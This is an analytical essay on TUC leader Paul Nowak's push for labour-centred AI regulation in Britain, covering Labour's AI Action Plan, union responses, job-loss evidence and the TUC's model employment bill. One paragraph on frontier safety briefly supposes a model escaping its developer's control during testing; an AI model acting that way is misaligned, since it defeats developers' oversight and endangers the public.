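# Paul Nowak's case for labour-centred AI regulation under the Labour government

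## Paul Nowak, the TUC and Labour's AI plans

Paul Nowak is the general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most British trade unions belong. He succeeded Frances O'Grady at the turn of 2023, having been her deputy since 2016. He had spent much of his earlier career at the TUC, and in a speech at Blyth in February 2026, which the TUC published, he recalled serving as its regional secretary in the North East more than two decades before. He believes that workers and their unions should help decide how employers introduce artificial intelligence and what rules govern it, and that workers should share in the money it makes. He pressed Conservative ministers for new legislation and then, from July 2024, pressed the Labour government. Several of the TUC's largest member unions help fund the Labour Party.

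In August 2025 the TUC gave its size as 5.5 million people in 48 unions, though one of its policy papers says 47. Those unions are independent. They recruit the members, sign the agreements with employers and call the strikes, and employers recognise individual unions such as Unite or Unison, never the TUC itself. The TUC's annual account to its unions, *General Council Report 2026* (2026), says that affiliates lead in the workplace, while the TUC supplies shared learning, capacity and coordination. When the actors' union Equity held an indicative ballot on AI protections, for example, the TUC helped to write the scripts and train the activists who contacted members. Members voted 99 per cent yes on a 75 per cent turnout, but the dispute and any settlement belonged to Equity.

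The TUC lobbies in its own name by drafting policy, answering government consultations and placing its people on official bodies. According to the TUC's *General Council Report 2025* (2025), its assistant general secretary, Kate Bell, sat on the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, and its director of organising was on the board of Skills England, the government's skills agency. The TUC cannot compel an employer to negotiate over software, so Nowak addresses most of his demands on AI to ministers. Bell also often speaks for the TUC on AI, and her statements are not always a guide to Nowak's.

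### Consultation, bargaining and algorithmic management

A "say" over technology can mean consultation or collective bargaining, and bargaining gives workers much more power. Suppose a haulage firm wants to fit cameras that watch its drivers in the cab. Under a duty of consultation, managers must tell the drivers or their union about the plan and consider any objections, such as that the cameras would run during rest breaks, but they may then fit the cameras anyway. Under collective bargaining, the firm and the union negotiate towards a settlement. The union might accept the cameras on condition that managers open the footage only after a collision, and if the talks fail it can ballot its members on a strike.

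Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, calls deals of this sort new technology agreements. In HR magazine's *Unite calls for workers to influence AI rollout*, a spokesperson said the union had won them in many workplaces, with conditions to protect jobs and pay, and wanted many more. The spokesperson hoped the agreements would prevent practices such as "obsessive in-cab monitoring of lorry drivers".

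Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, monitor, schedule, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. In a call centre, a program might time every call and break, score the staff, and send the lowest scorers' names to a supervisor with a warning letter already drafted. None of this needs an especially advanced AI model, but the AI law that Labour later promised concerned only the most advanced models.

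### What Nowak asked of the Conservatives

Nowak had been in office for about three months when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023. It proposed no new AI law. Ministers would rely on existing regulators, each in its own sector. The Morning Star's *Unions criticise government's ‘flimsy’ and ‘vague’ artificial Intelligence white paper* reported that Nowak accused them of "passing the buck". In *TUC criticises “flimsy” and “vague” Artificial Intelligence (AI) white paper*, he also complained that the regulators had received no clear guidance and that employment law was falling behind. He said employers were already using AI to "line-manage, hire and fire staff".

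The government confirmed its approach in February 2024. Nowak gave a more specific reply in a TUC (2024) statement, calling for "employment-specific legislation" and for working people to be included when government made AI policy. Before that year's general election, in the TUC's *Tories are “a danger” to living standards, workers’ rights and public services*, he contrasted Sunak's "warnings about future threats" with a refusal to legislate for workers facing discrimination now. In April 2024 the TUC also published its own draft law, the TUC model bill, with Bell as its spokesperson at the launch.

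Before Labour took office, Nowak had asked for a statute on AI in employment and for unions to have a place in ministers' policymaking.

### Labour's two promises of 2024

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised to ensure the safe development and use of AI models by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This resembled the first request but was mostly about frontier safety, the attempt to prevent severe harms from the most capable systems, such as large-scale misuse or loss of human control. A law drafted to those words would bind a company like OpenAI or Google DeepMind but put no duty on a haulage firm or a call centre.

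Labour did make a promise about the workplace in a separate document, its *Plan to Make Work Pay*, which set out its employment reforms. The plan said that proposals to introduce surveillance technologies would be subject to "consultation and negotiation ...", with the trade union or, where a workplace had none, elected staff representatives.

That wording is stronger than consultation alone because it adds negotiation, but it falls short of a veto. Redundancy law uses a similar formula. An employer planning to dismiss twenty or more people at one establishment within 90 days must consult "with a view to reaching agreement", but may go ahead with the dismissals if no agreement is reached. Read the same way, the pledge would require an employer to negotiate in earnest over monitoring software, but not to obtain consent. The pledge also covers only surveillance, so it would probably not apply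 to an algorithm that sifts job applications or one that sets shifts without monitoring anybody.

By August 2026 the promised AI Bill had not appeared, and the TUC was still pressing for full delivery of the surveillance pledge.

### The Action Plan

On 13 January 2025, six months into its term, the Starmer government published its main statement on AI, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had commissioned it soon after the election from Matt Clifford, a tech entrepreneur and chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its fifty recommendations aimed to promote growth by building more AI in Britain and getting far more organisations to use it. Clifford's first principle was "Be on the side of innovators".

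Most of the recommendations were meant to increase the supply of computing power, data and skilled workers. Clifford wanted publicly funded computing power for AI researchers to grow at least twentyfold by 2030, and he proposed "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get planning permission and electricity faster. He asked ministers to open at least five valuable public data sets to researchers and companies, and to train tens of thousands more AI specialists. Government departments would look for uses of AI, pilot them quickly and expand the ones that worked. To make the country "an AI maker, not an AI taker", a new unit called UK Sovereign AI would invest in British companies at the frontier of AI.

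Nowak had complained in 2023 that existing regulators lacked the guidance to protect people at work, whereas Clifford feared that they would lack the incentive to promote innovation. Clifford recommended that every regulator report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven growth. If this proved too weak, he suggested, ministers might set up a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and the power to license pilot products despite sector rules.

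The plan offers workers better services and retraining. In his foreword, Kyle holds out the prospect of AI that "directly benefits working people" by improving health care, education and their dealings with government, and that creates opportunities at work as well as threatening established patterns. In Recommendation 19, Clifford accepts that AI will replace some jobs and tells government to provide enough chances to retrain. But he gives workers no part in deciding whether or how an employer adopts an AI system, and the plan never mentions trade unions, collective bargaining or workforce consultation.

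The omission is clearest where a union might have fitted. "AI Sector Champions" were to draw up adoption plans for whole industries, working with "industry and government". To spread AI around the country, Clifford turned to trade bodies and other local intermediaries that could support business leaders. His evidence also leaned towards business. The claim that AI assistants free up to 20 per cent of an employee's time is footnoted to interviews with business leaders, and the headline estimate of £400 billion in extra economic output by 2030 came from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in Britain. Both figures may be right, but a manager's estimate of time saved doesn't show what happened to that time, which is a large part of what a union would want to know.

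The UK government published its response on the same day. It agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations, partially agreed to two, and on copyright pointed to a consultation already under way. The response did mention unions, in two replies about skills, which said Skills England would bring them together with businesses, training providers and government to assess what training the country needed and help meet that need. On Clifford's call for clarity about frontier models, ministers promised to consult on legislation covering "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful systems. This formally maintained the manifesto promise, but the response made no similar commitment on the surveillance pledge.

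### The reaction that week

When the BBC asked Starmer about AI and jobs at the plan's launch, he replied, "The question isn't the loss of jobs, it's the change in jobs," and gave the example of a doctor who spends less time on notes and more with the patient (LabourList, *AI*, 2025). The same article quoted Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank broadly friendly to Labour, who was much less certain of the outcome. The institute's modelling ranged from eight million lost jobs with no economic gain to no lost jobs and gains of up to £306 billion a year.

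Nowak's view of the Action Plan that week is hard to establish. When the TUC reviewed its AI work for the year, it described a manifesto for creative workers, guidance on algorithmic management that the Welsh government adopted, and lobbying based on the model bill, but it recorded no response to the Action Plan. The Morning Star's *Starmer's AI bid risks a ‘race to the bottom for workers’* (2025) attributed the warning in its headline to "unions and experts", which is too vague to show that it came from Nowak or the TUC.

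The closest to a TUC statement came from Mike Clancy, who led for the federation on digital matters but spoke as general secretary of Prospect, a union of specialists and professionals. His statement appeared in *UK can benefit from AI but we need fairness, transparency* (2025), published by Bectu, Prospect's arm for film, television and theatre workers. Clancy thought the government was right to have a plan. He asked for copyright protection and for openness about which creative work developers had used to train their models. Bectu found the announcement thin on this subject. The plan did touch on it, but Clifford wanted Britain's rules on text and data mining to be at least as competitive as the EU's. For the civil service, Clancy wanted AI introduced "in consultation with their workforce, not imposed on them".

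Unite was blunter. Its general secretary, Sharon Graham, said AI at work must happen "with workers and not to workers", and warned in particular that algorithms could entrench discrimination in decisions about recruitment, performance assessment and discipline. A Unite spokesperson told HR magazine that the remedy was collective bargaining, and that the union was "entirely opposed" to algorithms in recruitment and other personnel decisions. Unison, the main public service union, asked for "proper input from workers" so that ministers would not hear only from big tech.

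Everyone on the union side wanted workers involved, but their demands differed. Clancy's formula for the civil service, unlike Unite's, would leave the final decision to the employer.

Groups outside the unions responded more warmly. The CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, welcomed the plan to use more AI in public services, which it said could bring "significant productivity gains" to the economy. It also called for human oversight, citing its own poll of more than 1,500 people, in which six in ten would trust AI to inform important decisions at work but not to make them. It wanted clear guidance from employers, with the HR profession at the forefront of the discussion, and did not mention unions. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research body that had just spent three years reviewing technology and wellbeing, was "encouraged" by the government's ambition. Its reservation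 was closer to Nowak's concerns. It said growth and productivity are "not ends in themselves" and hoped the result would be more good work (IFOW, 2025). It made no proposal that week about who should hold power in the workplace.

### From Starmer to Burnham

Starmer announced in June 2026 that he would resign, with the plan unfinished. Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced him as Labour leader on 17 July and as prime minister on 20 July. Burnham spoke of moving power out of Westminster and putting life's essentials under stronger public control. Lawless (2026), in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, called this opening vision "ambitious but vague".

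In his foreword to that summer's TUC report, Nowak urged "the new leadership team in Downing Street" to put workers, families and pensioners first and to finish the Make Work Pay programme. He gave parental leave, bringing outsourced public services back in-house, and a right to disconnect from work as examples of what remained to be done. He later described AI as "already transforming many of our industries", but didn't mention the surveillance pledge, which appears in the policy chapter.

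## The argument for giving workers a say over AI

Nowak made his case most fully at Blyth, a former coal port in Northumberland, on 6 February 2026. The TUC's *Speech listing* has six speeches he gave as general secretary up to that month, and only this one has AI in its title. Blyth was about to get a very large data centre complex in one of the government's AI Growth Zones.

Nowak (2026) began by saying that AI could destroy jobs, deskill a generation of workers and deepen inequality, but could also raise productivity, help people to be more creative and produce a "digital dividend" to spend on the public good. He admitted that these claims might seem contradictory, but thought political choices would determine which outcome prevailed. If Britain left the decision to the market, he warned, it risked another wave of "1980s-style social and economic destruction". He argued that workers should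 help shape how AI is introduced because they know the jobs it is changing, and that they should get a share of the money it makes.

The last step in this argument needs more support than the rest. Knowing a job well gives workers useful things to tell a manager, but that alone does not entitle them to a vote on the decision, still less to a share of the profits. To justify more than consultation, Nowak relies on fairness. He quoted the adage "nothing about us, without us", which implies that people who bear the risk of a change should have some control over it.

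### Intervention, Investment, Involvement

Nowak summed up his programme as "Intervention, Investment, Involvement". Most of his proposals fit under these three words, though he didn't sort them that way himself. Under intervention, government would give contracts for AI and digital services to firms that offer good jobs and training. It would also change the tax system so that companies still had a reason to invest but the public shared in the return. Under investment, he wanted the tens of billions that he said the country spends on AI research and development to go towards "socially useful technology", and he wanted more money for retraining. He suggested a universal learning allowance to support people who study while out of work or changing jobs. Involvement covers collective bargaining over AI and reforms to company governance that give workers a voice.

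He also called for a "just transition", a phrase unions use in climate policy. They argue that when a government shuts coal plants to cut emissions, it should plan retraining, income support and new industry beforehand with the workers and their towns, so that they don't bear the losses from a policy that benefits everybody. Nowak wanted the same for people whose jobs AI displaces. The options he listed included moving workers into sectors with shortages, temporary job subsidies for the hardest-hit companies, and stronger unemployment insurance.

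The comparison works better for supporting workers than for planning ahead. A government that decides to close a power station knows which one and roughly when, so it can start retraining the staff years ahead. With AI, thousands of employers, rather than a minister, decide separately when they no longer need a role such as junior insurance claims handler, and they often cut the job by not replacing someone who leaves. A learning allowance open to anyone would suit that uncertainty better than a scheme for particular towns or industries, which would require predicting where jobs will be lost.

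### The job figures

Nowak told the audience at Blyth that four in ten bosses say AI is allowing them to cut jobs. The figure almost certainly comes from *Flourishing in the AI Workforce* (2025), a study by BSI, Britain's national standards body. In an August 2025 poll of more than 850 business leaders from seven countries, including China, Japan and the United States, 41 per cent said AI was enabling them to reduce headcount. The figure is therefore not specific to Britain, and because it is a share of business leaders, it does not show how many jobs they cut.

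He then cited a Morgan Stanley study from the previous week, which he said showed that Britain "is losing more jobs than it creates because of AI". Nowak repeated the claim faithfully, as his wording is very close to the opening line of the Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2026), but the survey behind it was narrow. Morgan Stanley questioned firms that had used AI for at least a year in five industries: consumer staples and retail, real estate, transport, health-care equipment and cars. The British firms reported a net loss of 8 per cent of their jobs to AI over twelve months, twice the international average. According to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a license to reduce headcount*, they had lost 23 per cent of jobs and made new hires equal to 15 per cent. Pound Sterling Live reported a later Morgan Stanley survey of banks, technology companies and professional services firms,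 in which the British loss was 6 per cent and the average 5 per cent.

The economy as a whole did not see job losses on this scale. Official figures from April 2026 show that the number of employees on British payrolls fell by 74,000 over the year, about a quarter of one per cent of the roughly 30 million total. Either the surveyed firms were unusual or their managers were attributing some cuts to AI that they would have made anyway.

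Nowak left out the result that best supports his argument. British firms in the first survey reported a productivity gain of 11.5 per cent. American firms reported almost the same gain, yet they created more jobs than they cut. So similar gains from AI can go with different effects on employment, as his argument requires. It is much harder to tell which policies make the difference. German works councils, which employees elect, have legal rights over monitoring technology, and German firms did better than British ones in both surveys. But the United States did best in the first, and its unions are weaker than Britain's. Bloomberg also linked Britain's hiring problems to higher employer taxes and large rises in the minimum wage, and the TUC has campaigned for a higher minimum wage for years.

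*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP to follow employment since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. It finds no widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier, and there was nothing comparable among experienced workers. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it more to complement workers.

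Researchers dispute whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the research and called that explanation flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as only suggestive. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or allow for exposure to higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was widely used.

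Findings from other countries are mixed. In October 2026, French researchers reported in the Banque de France's *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen further in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. They found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. In Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) of Statistics Canada found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment had generally grown whatever the exposure to AI. A newer study from the agency, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young people had also dropped in jobs with little exposure.

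Britain looks more like the United States and France. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites research that found similar harm to the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in America and Britain. Bloomberg calculated that British vacancies in the jobs AI is likely to affect had fallen 37 per cent since 2022, against 26 per cent elsewhere. Nowak said at Blyth that there was evidence of a slowdown in entry-level and graduate jobs, which was his most modest remark about jobs there and the best supported. No one has established his larger claim about net losses. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that it was too early to determine AI's total effect.

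### The comparison with the 1980s

In the 1980s whole pits, steelworks and shipyards closed, and towns lost their main employers. By contrast, the job losses that researchers have linked to AI so far consist mostly of young people not getting a first job, and they vary more by occupation and age than by place.

This is a problem for Nowak's remedy, because a union bargains mainly for people who already have jobs. Staff at a call centre might win a promise of no redundancies, and the company could keep it by hiring nobody for three years. Some unions also negotiate over apprenticeships and recruitment, but the twenty-two-year-olds with most at stake would not take part in those negotiations and probably would not belong to the union.

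Nowak's history is open to challenge too. The coal industry was state-owned, so a public board closed the pits, under a government that wanted them closed. TUC unions entered the decade with about 12 million members, more than double today's number, and could not prevent what followed. Nowak said at Blyth that rapid technological change "only delivers social progress when workers and unions are empowered". He could answer that Margaret Thatcher's governments took much of that power away by law, and that their part in the closures confirms how much political choices matter. I think that answer is fair, but it makes his case depend on a friendly government at least as much as on strong unions.

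### Does involving workers make adoption go better?

Nowak offered no research to support his view that workers' knowledge improves the introduction of AI. The closest support comes from surveys by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) reported in *The impact of AI on the workplace*. The surveys covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance across seven countries, including Britain. About four in five of the workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and consultation was associated with better outcomes for workers. But employers who consult their staff may well also train them better and treat them better in other ways, which could explain the association. The surveys were also carried out in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

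The causal evidence comes from outside AI, from German company boards. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studies a reform that abruptly ended the requirement to give workers a third of board seats, but only for stock corporations founded after August 1994. Slightly older ones had to keep their worker directors. Companies founded just before and just after the cut-off should otherwise be much alike, so later differences between them can be attributed to the seats. The firms with worker directors built up more capital, although many economists would expect owners to invest less once workers have power over the company. Those firms did not pay higher wages for comparable work or share more of their profits with staff.

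A minority of seats on a board is very different from a union agreement about software. Still, the German result supports Nowak's case in that workers shared in decisions without deterring investment. It also weakens his case, because workers gained no digital dividend. Securing one probably requires bargaining over pay or a change in taxes, and Nowak asked for both.

*Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces* (Shipton, 2026) describes a report by TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh body, that followed a workshop with 20 union reps. The report concluded that workers are often left out of discussions about AI. The reps are well placed to describe being ignored, but without a comparison group, we can't tell from their accounts whether adoption goes better at employers who listen.

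### The 2025 poll

In July 2025 the polling company Survation surveyed an online panel of 2,605 British adults about AI for the TUC. Half agreed that workers and unions should have an equal say with business in shaping the future of AI and technology in the UK, 17 per cent were opposed, and a third took neither side. Support was 65 per cent among Labour voters and 71 per cent among those switching from Labour to the Greens.

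The TUC's announcement gives only a paraphrase of the question, and the exact wording matters because "an equal say" is easy to agree with. Some respondents may have pictured a seat on an advisory committee, others a veto over their employer's software. The paraphrase also puts workers and unions together, so a person who wanted staff consulted but disliked unions could have said yes. It includes no drawbacks, such as slower adoption or lower profits. The poll is decent evidence of goodwill towards the idea, but it cannot show how many people would support a particular law.

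Nowak said at Blyth that the "vast majority" wanted unions to have at least an equal say with business. He may have been thinking of another TUC poll, but if he meant this one, he badly overstated its result.

### Growth and frontier safety

Nowak wants growth, provided that workers benefit from it. That September, Nowak (2026), in *TUC Congress 2026*, asked "What's the point of GDP going up" if wages weren't going up too. At Blyth he welcomed productivity gains and said the tax system should encourage companies to invest in new technology, but he also wanted regulation to stop employers "cynically automating jobs solely in the pursuit of shareholder value". On this point he puts protecting workers ahead of growth. If a company replaced its call-centre staff with software and paid the savings out in dividends, Nowak would want the law to prevent it, even though this is the sort of thing the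 Action Plan set out to encourage. He did not explain how a regulator could tell cynical automation from other automation, which would be hard because most companies automate to make money.

He said nothing at Blyth about catastrophic risk. When he said that AI "is not some other-worldly force", he was telling his audience that unions and governments could still influence what happened, not expressing scepticism about such risk. He took AI's arrival for granted. He closed with a quotation about a coming revolution whose character people can affect but whose "inevitability" they cannot alter, crediting it to John F. Kennedy, although Robert Kennedy said it. Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, had spoken as technology secretary the week before of the changes AI "inevitably brings". If AI is coming regardless, the remaining questions are on what terms it arrives and how its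 gains are shared, and nobody asks whether companies should build the most dangerous models at all.

The TUC as a body has been more dismissive. Just before Sunak's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it co-ordinated an open letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed, including Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They complained that the summit shut out most of the people AI affects and spent too much time speculating about "remote 'existential risks'" from frontier models, while the companies that build those models were trying to shape the rules. They wrote that millions of people already faced harms such as being sacked by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan. They accepted that there would be future risks to manage, and argued that dealing with present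 ones would lay the foundations for doing so. Kate Bell spoke for the TUC that day. A year later, the TUC's Congress carried a motion, *C16 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that also mentioned possible threats from AI to democratic systems.

Nowak came closest to discussing frontier safety in 2024, when he complained that Sunak warned of future threats while refusing to legislate for workers. He was attacking Sunak's priorities and did not call the threats imaginary. This suggests that he leaves frontier safety aside rather than rejecting it.

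People who worry about frontier safety can object that workplace rules cannot contain a dangerous model. A union at a bank can negotiate over which tasks a model does and who checks its work, but it cannot inspect how the developer trained the model, prevent a thief from copying it, or stop somebody abroad from using it to attack a power grid. A model might escape its developer's control during testing, before any employer had bought it. The bank and its union might also agree on a system that endangered everyone else. And if Parliament has time for only one AI law, working on rules for scheduling software would take time away from frontier safety.

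Nowak could reply that his proposals were never meant for that job. Rules for employers and rules for developers can exist side by side, and Labour promised some of each in 2024. A better reply, which he did not make, is that staff at AI companies are often the first to see that a model is unsafe or that a manager has skipped a test, and they would find it easier to speak up if they had union support and legal protection against dismissal. Nowak did point out at Blyth that unions represent some of the technicians and scientists who develop AI. But most of the leading developers are American, so British employment law would cover only part of their workforce. Staff who raised the alarm would also need an authority with the power to stop a release, which would require a frontier safety law.

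## The laws and bargaining rights the TUC proposes

The TUC's model bill is the fullest version of the employment law Nowak has asked ministers for. Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters (2024), employment barristers at Cloisters chambers in London, drafted the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* for a taskforce the TUC set up in September 2023. Kate Bell and Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher, co-chaired the taskforce. Its advisory committee included unions, MPs from several parties, the CIPD and techUK, the technology industry's trade body. Sitting on the committee did not mean endorsing the bill, which the TUC presents as its own policy.

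### Which decisions the bill covers

Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" decisions. A decision is high-risk if an AI system takes or supports it and it could affect someone's legal rights or have a similarly significant effect. Allen and Masters list decisions that a tribunal would presume to be high-risk unless the employer proved otherwise. The list includes decisions about hiring, pay, working hours, performance assessment, discipline and dismissal.

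The bill would apply broadly. In their notes, Allen and Masters give the example of a supermarket chain that uses software to set shifts based on footfall and the weather. The bill would cover this software even though it uses no data about the staff. It would not cover a bottle factory's use of AI to decide how many bottles to make each month, as long as shifts stay the same, because that system decides nothing about workers.

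### A warehouse with 400 staff

Suppose a warehouse with 400 staff buys software that sets their shifts, scores their work and recommends a disciplinary warning for anyone whose score stays low. Hours and discipline are both on the list, so all the duties would apply.

The employer would start with a written risk assessment. Allen and Masters want it to describe the software and its supply chain, the data and logic behind its decisions, and how managers will check its accuracy. It would also have to cover risks to staff under safety, equality, human rights and data protection law, and the measures planned to remove those risks. The employer would repeat the assessment at least once a year, adding how often the system had been wrong and how often a person had changed its decisions.

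Part of this is already law. According to Computer Weekly, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has advised that employers must carry out an impact assessment when monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers. Software that scores 400 people for discipline almost certainly meets that test. The bill would require the assessment to cover a wider range of risks and employers to show it to staff.

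At least a month before the software went live, employers would have to share the assessment with staff, listen to their concerns and discuss how to deal with any harmful features. They would also have to consult the recognised union or, if there was none, elected representatives, "with a view to reaching agreement". As with redundancies, the employer could go ahead if the talks failed. Employers would have to include casual staff who are legally "workers" rather than "employees" in the direct discussions, but the duty to consult representatives would cover only employees.

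Today the warehouse has no general duty to consult about software, though it may have narrower ones. Employers must consult union safety representatives about the health and safety consequences of new technology. Under regulations from 2004, fifteen of the 400 employees could also ask for a standing arrangement to inform and consult staff, which would normally cover major changes to how they work. The ICO's guidance goes further than the law. According to the law firm BCLP's *Watching employers watching their workers*, employers should consult the people they plan to monitor unless they have a good reason not to, and should record any decision not to consult.

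In principle, the union could complain to an employment tribunal if managers skipped the consultation. But the clause meant to create this right refers to the wrong sections of the 1992 Act on trade unions, so Parliament would have to correct it.

Within three months of first using the software, the employer would have to enter it in a register open to workers and jobseekers. The entry would state what the software is for, what types of data it uses and which decisions it contributes to.

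A picker who receives a warning could ask in writing for an explanation of how the decision affected her personally, and the employer would have 28 days to give one. She could also ask for a human review by a trained person with the power to change the decision. Both rights have exceptions, and one looks like a serious drafting mistake. The employer may refuse the review if it is "not reasonably practicable" to provide an explanation. Read literally, this would deny the picker a review when she needs it most, because nobody can explain the software.

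Current law gives the picker less protection. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force in February 2026, requires employers to tell people about significant decisions that software makes alone, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These rights apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement". If a supervisor properly reviews the picker's score before issuing the warning, they do not apply, but the bill still would because software supported the decision.

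It can be hard to tell whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision. In the ICO's examples in *What do we need to do if we use monitoring tools*, the rules on automated decisions didn't apply when a courier firm's manager looked at tracking data and spoke to the driver before giving a warning, but they did apply when a firm set pay entirely by automated monitoring. The guidance predates the 2025 Act, but the Act keeps the distinction. A supervisor who approves fifty warnings in ten minutes is probably not meaningfully involved, though a worker may struggle to prove how long the supervisor took.

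#### Dismissal and discrimination

If the warehouse then sacked the picker, and the main reason was its "unfair reliance" on the software, the dismissal would be automatically unfair. The employer would have to prove that its use of the software was fair, and the tribunal would check whether it had carried out the earlier steps. She could claim from her first day in the job, whereas an ordinary unfair dismissal claim currently requires two years' service, which falls to six months in January 2027.

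She might instead suspect that the scores penalise women. Under the Equality Act 2010, she must first show facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, which is difficult when she can't see how the system produces the scores. Allen and Masters propose requiring the employer to prove that neither the software nor anyone using it had discriminated.

The employer would have a defence if it had bought the system without modifying it, audited it beforehand and put safeguards in place. But the audit must cover "each stage" of the supply chain, which the bill defines as going back to the collection of training data. Few warehouse operators could inspect that themselves, so most would have to rely on certificates from the supplier. An employer would also lose the defence if it used the software for a purpose it had not originally envisaged, such as disciplining staff with a system bought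 only to plan shifts.

#### Data, emotions and working hours

A union could request the data about its members that the employer uses for AI decisions, going back up to a year. The employer wouldn't have to recognise the union, so one with only a few dozen members in a warehouse could make a request. The employer would have two months to supply the data, anonymised unless members agreed otherwise, and any member could opt out. If the data were detailed enough, the union could check whether night-shift workers get lower scores for the same work.

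The bill would also ban the warehouse from using emotion recognition in high-risk decisions, but only where it disadvantages the worker. The bill's definition includes software that infers attention or intentions from biometric data, such as software that uses camera footage to estimate whether somebody is concentrating.

The right to disconnect has less to do with AI. It would let employees ignore work messages outside their normal hours, except in an emergency or where a collective or workforce agreement provided otherwise. Workers in the warehouse, for example, would not have to answer the shift app at eleven at night.

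#### Penalties and allowances for innovation

For most breaches, a tribunal could award compensation and recommend changes, such as retraining managers or abandoning a system that the employer cannot explain, but it could not order the employer to switch the system off. Allen and Masters left the main limits on compensation as "£xx", so it is not yet clear how strongly the bill would deter a large employer. If an employer ignores a recommendation, one clause sets the limit at the maximum for the heaviest data protection fines, while another leaves the amount blank.

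Employers would have two years to prepare after the bill became law. Ministers could relax several of the main duties for businesses with fewer than ten employees. Developers could test new systems in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial during which specified parts of the law would not apply.

### Forty junior staff replaced by AI agents

Suppose instead that an insurance firm uses AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, to do the work of 40 junior claims handlers. The agents are AI systems, but they make decisions about claims, not employees. If managers, rather than an AI system, decide to abolish the jobs, that decision is not high-risk under the bill, so the firm would owe the 40 handlers no AI risk assessment, consultation or human review.

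The bill would apply if the firm had 60 handlers and used software to choose which 40 to dismiss. A handler could then demand an explanation of the choice and might claim unfair dismissal. The bill might also apply if managers had asked an AI system which posts to cut, since the system would have supported their decision. In either case, complying with the bill would improve the process but might not save any jobs.

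Redundancy law matters much more here. If the firm dismisses the 40 together, it must begin consulting at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect. The consultation must cover ways to avoid dismissals, reduce their number and soften their consequences. If the firm fails to consult, a tribunal can award each affected employee up to 180 days' pay, a limit that doubled in April 2026.

Statutory redundancy pay is meagre for people at the start of their careers. Employees qualify only after two years' service, and a 25-year-old with three years at a firm is owed three weeks' pay, subject to a weekly cap. The firm could avoid paying even this by leaving posts empty as people resign.

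### The August 2025 strategy

In August 2025, the TUC's *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy* set out how government could influence which technologies companies develop and who profits from them. Its author, Adam Cantwell-Corn, leads the TUC's policy work on technology.

He starts with public research funding for science and technology, which the government plans to raise to £22.5 billion a year by 2028/29. Under his proposal, research agencies would have to involve workers and unions when they set priorities and assess technologies that affect jobs. In its summary, the TUC also calls for conditions on AI funding so that workers are "supported, rather than deskilled or replaced". His model is a 2022 US law that gave unions a formal role in part of the National Science Foundation, although he warns that the Trump administration has put the resulting programmes at risk.

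Ministers can also use procurement to influence suppliers. Cantwell-Corn puts public spending on private technology suppliers at £14 billion a year, and he wants contracts to require union access and recognition, decent conditions and training. Public bodies would build their own AI systems by default and buy them only where they lacked the capacity to build them. They would also combine their purchasing so that individual schools, for instance, would not have to negotiate alone with a software company.

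His best example of why staff should be involved comes from the Legal Aid Agency, which introduced a system for assessing barristers' fee claims in 2016 without consulting its case workers. The system got 19 per cent of claims wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the case workers, and a union representative was central to finding the problem. Cantwell-Corn takes this single case from the campaign group Connected by Data, but unlike most of the evidence on consultation, it includes an error rate for the people the system replaced.

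The digital dividend would come partly through bargaining. When a union wins recognition through the statutory procedure, the employer must negotiate with it only over pay, hours and holidays. Cantwell-Corn would add training, the organisation of work and new technology to that list. At the warehouse, a union could then bargain over the disciplinary scores as well as the shifts. He would also extend sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers set standards for a whole industry, beyond social care. Those standards could cover the insurance firm even if none of its staff had joined a union.

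Companies with more than 250 staff would have to give a third of board seats to directors elected by the workforce. The German companies discussed earlier had the same share, and their worker directors were associated with more investment but not higher pay. Relying on board seats for the dividend would therefore be risky.

The TUC would tax capital gains at the same rates as income and consider a higher surcharge on bank profits. Cantwell-Corn also favours wealth taxes, and he wants ministers to examine whether the tax system could reward technology that makes workers more productive over technology that replaces them. He proposes better out-of-work benefits and more retraining for people who lose their jobs, and he would oblige employers to invest more in skills. He says British employers spend half as much on training per employee as the EU average.

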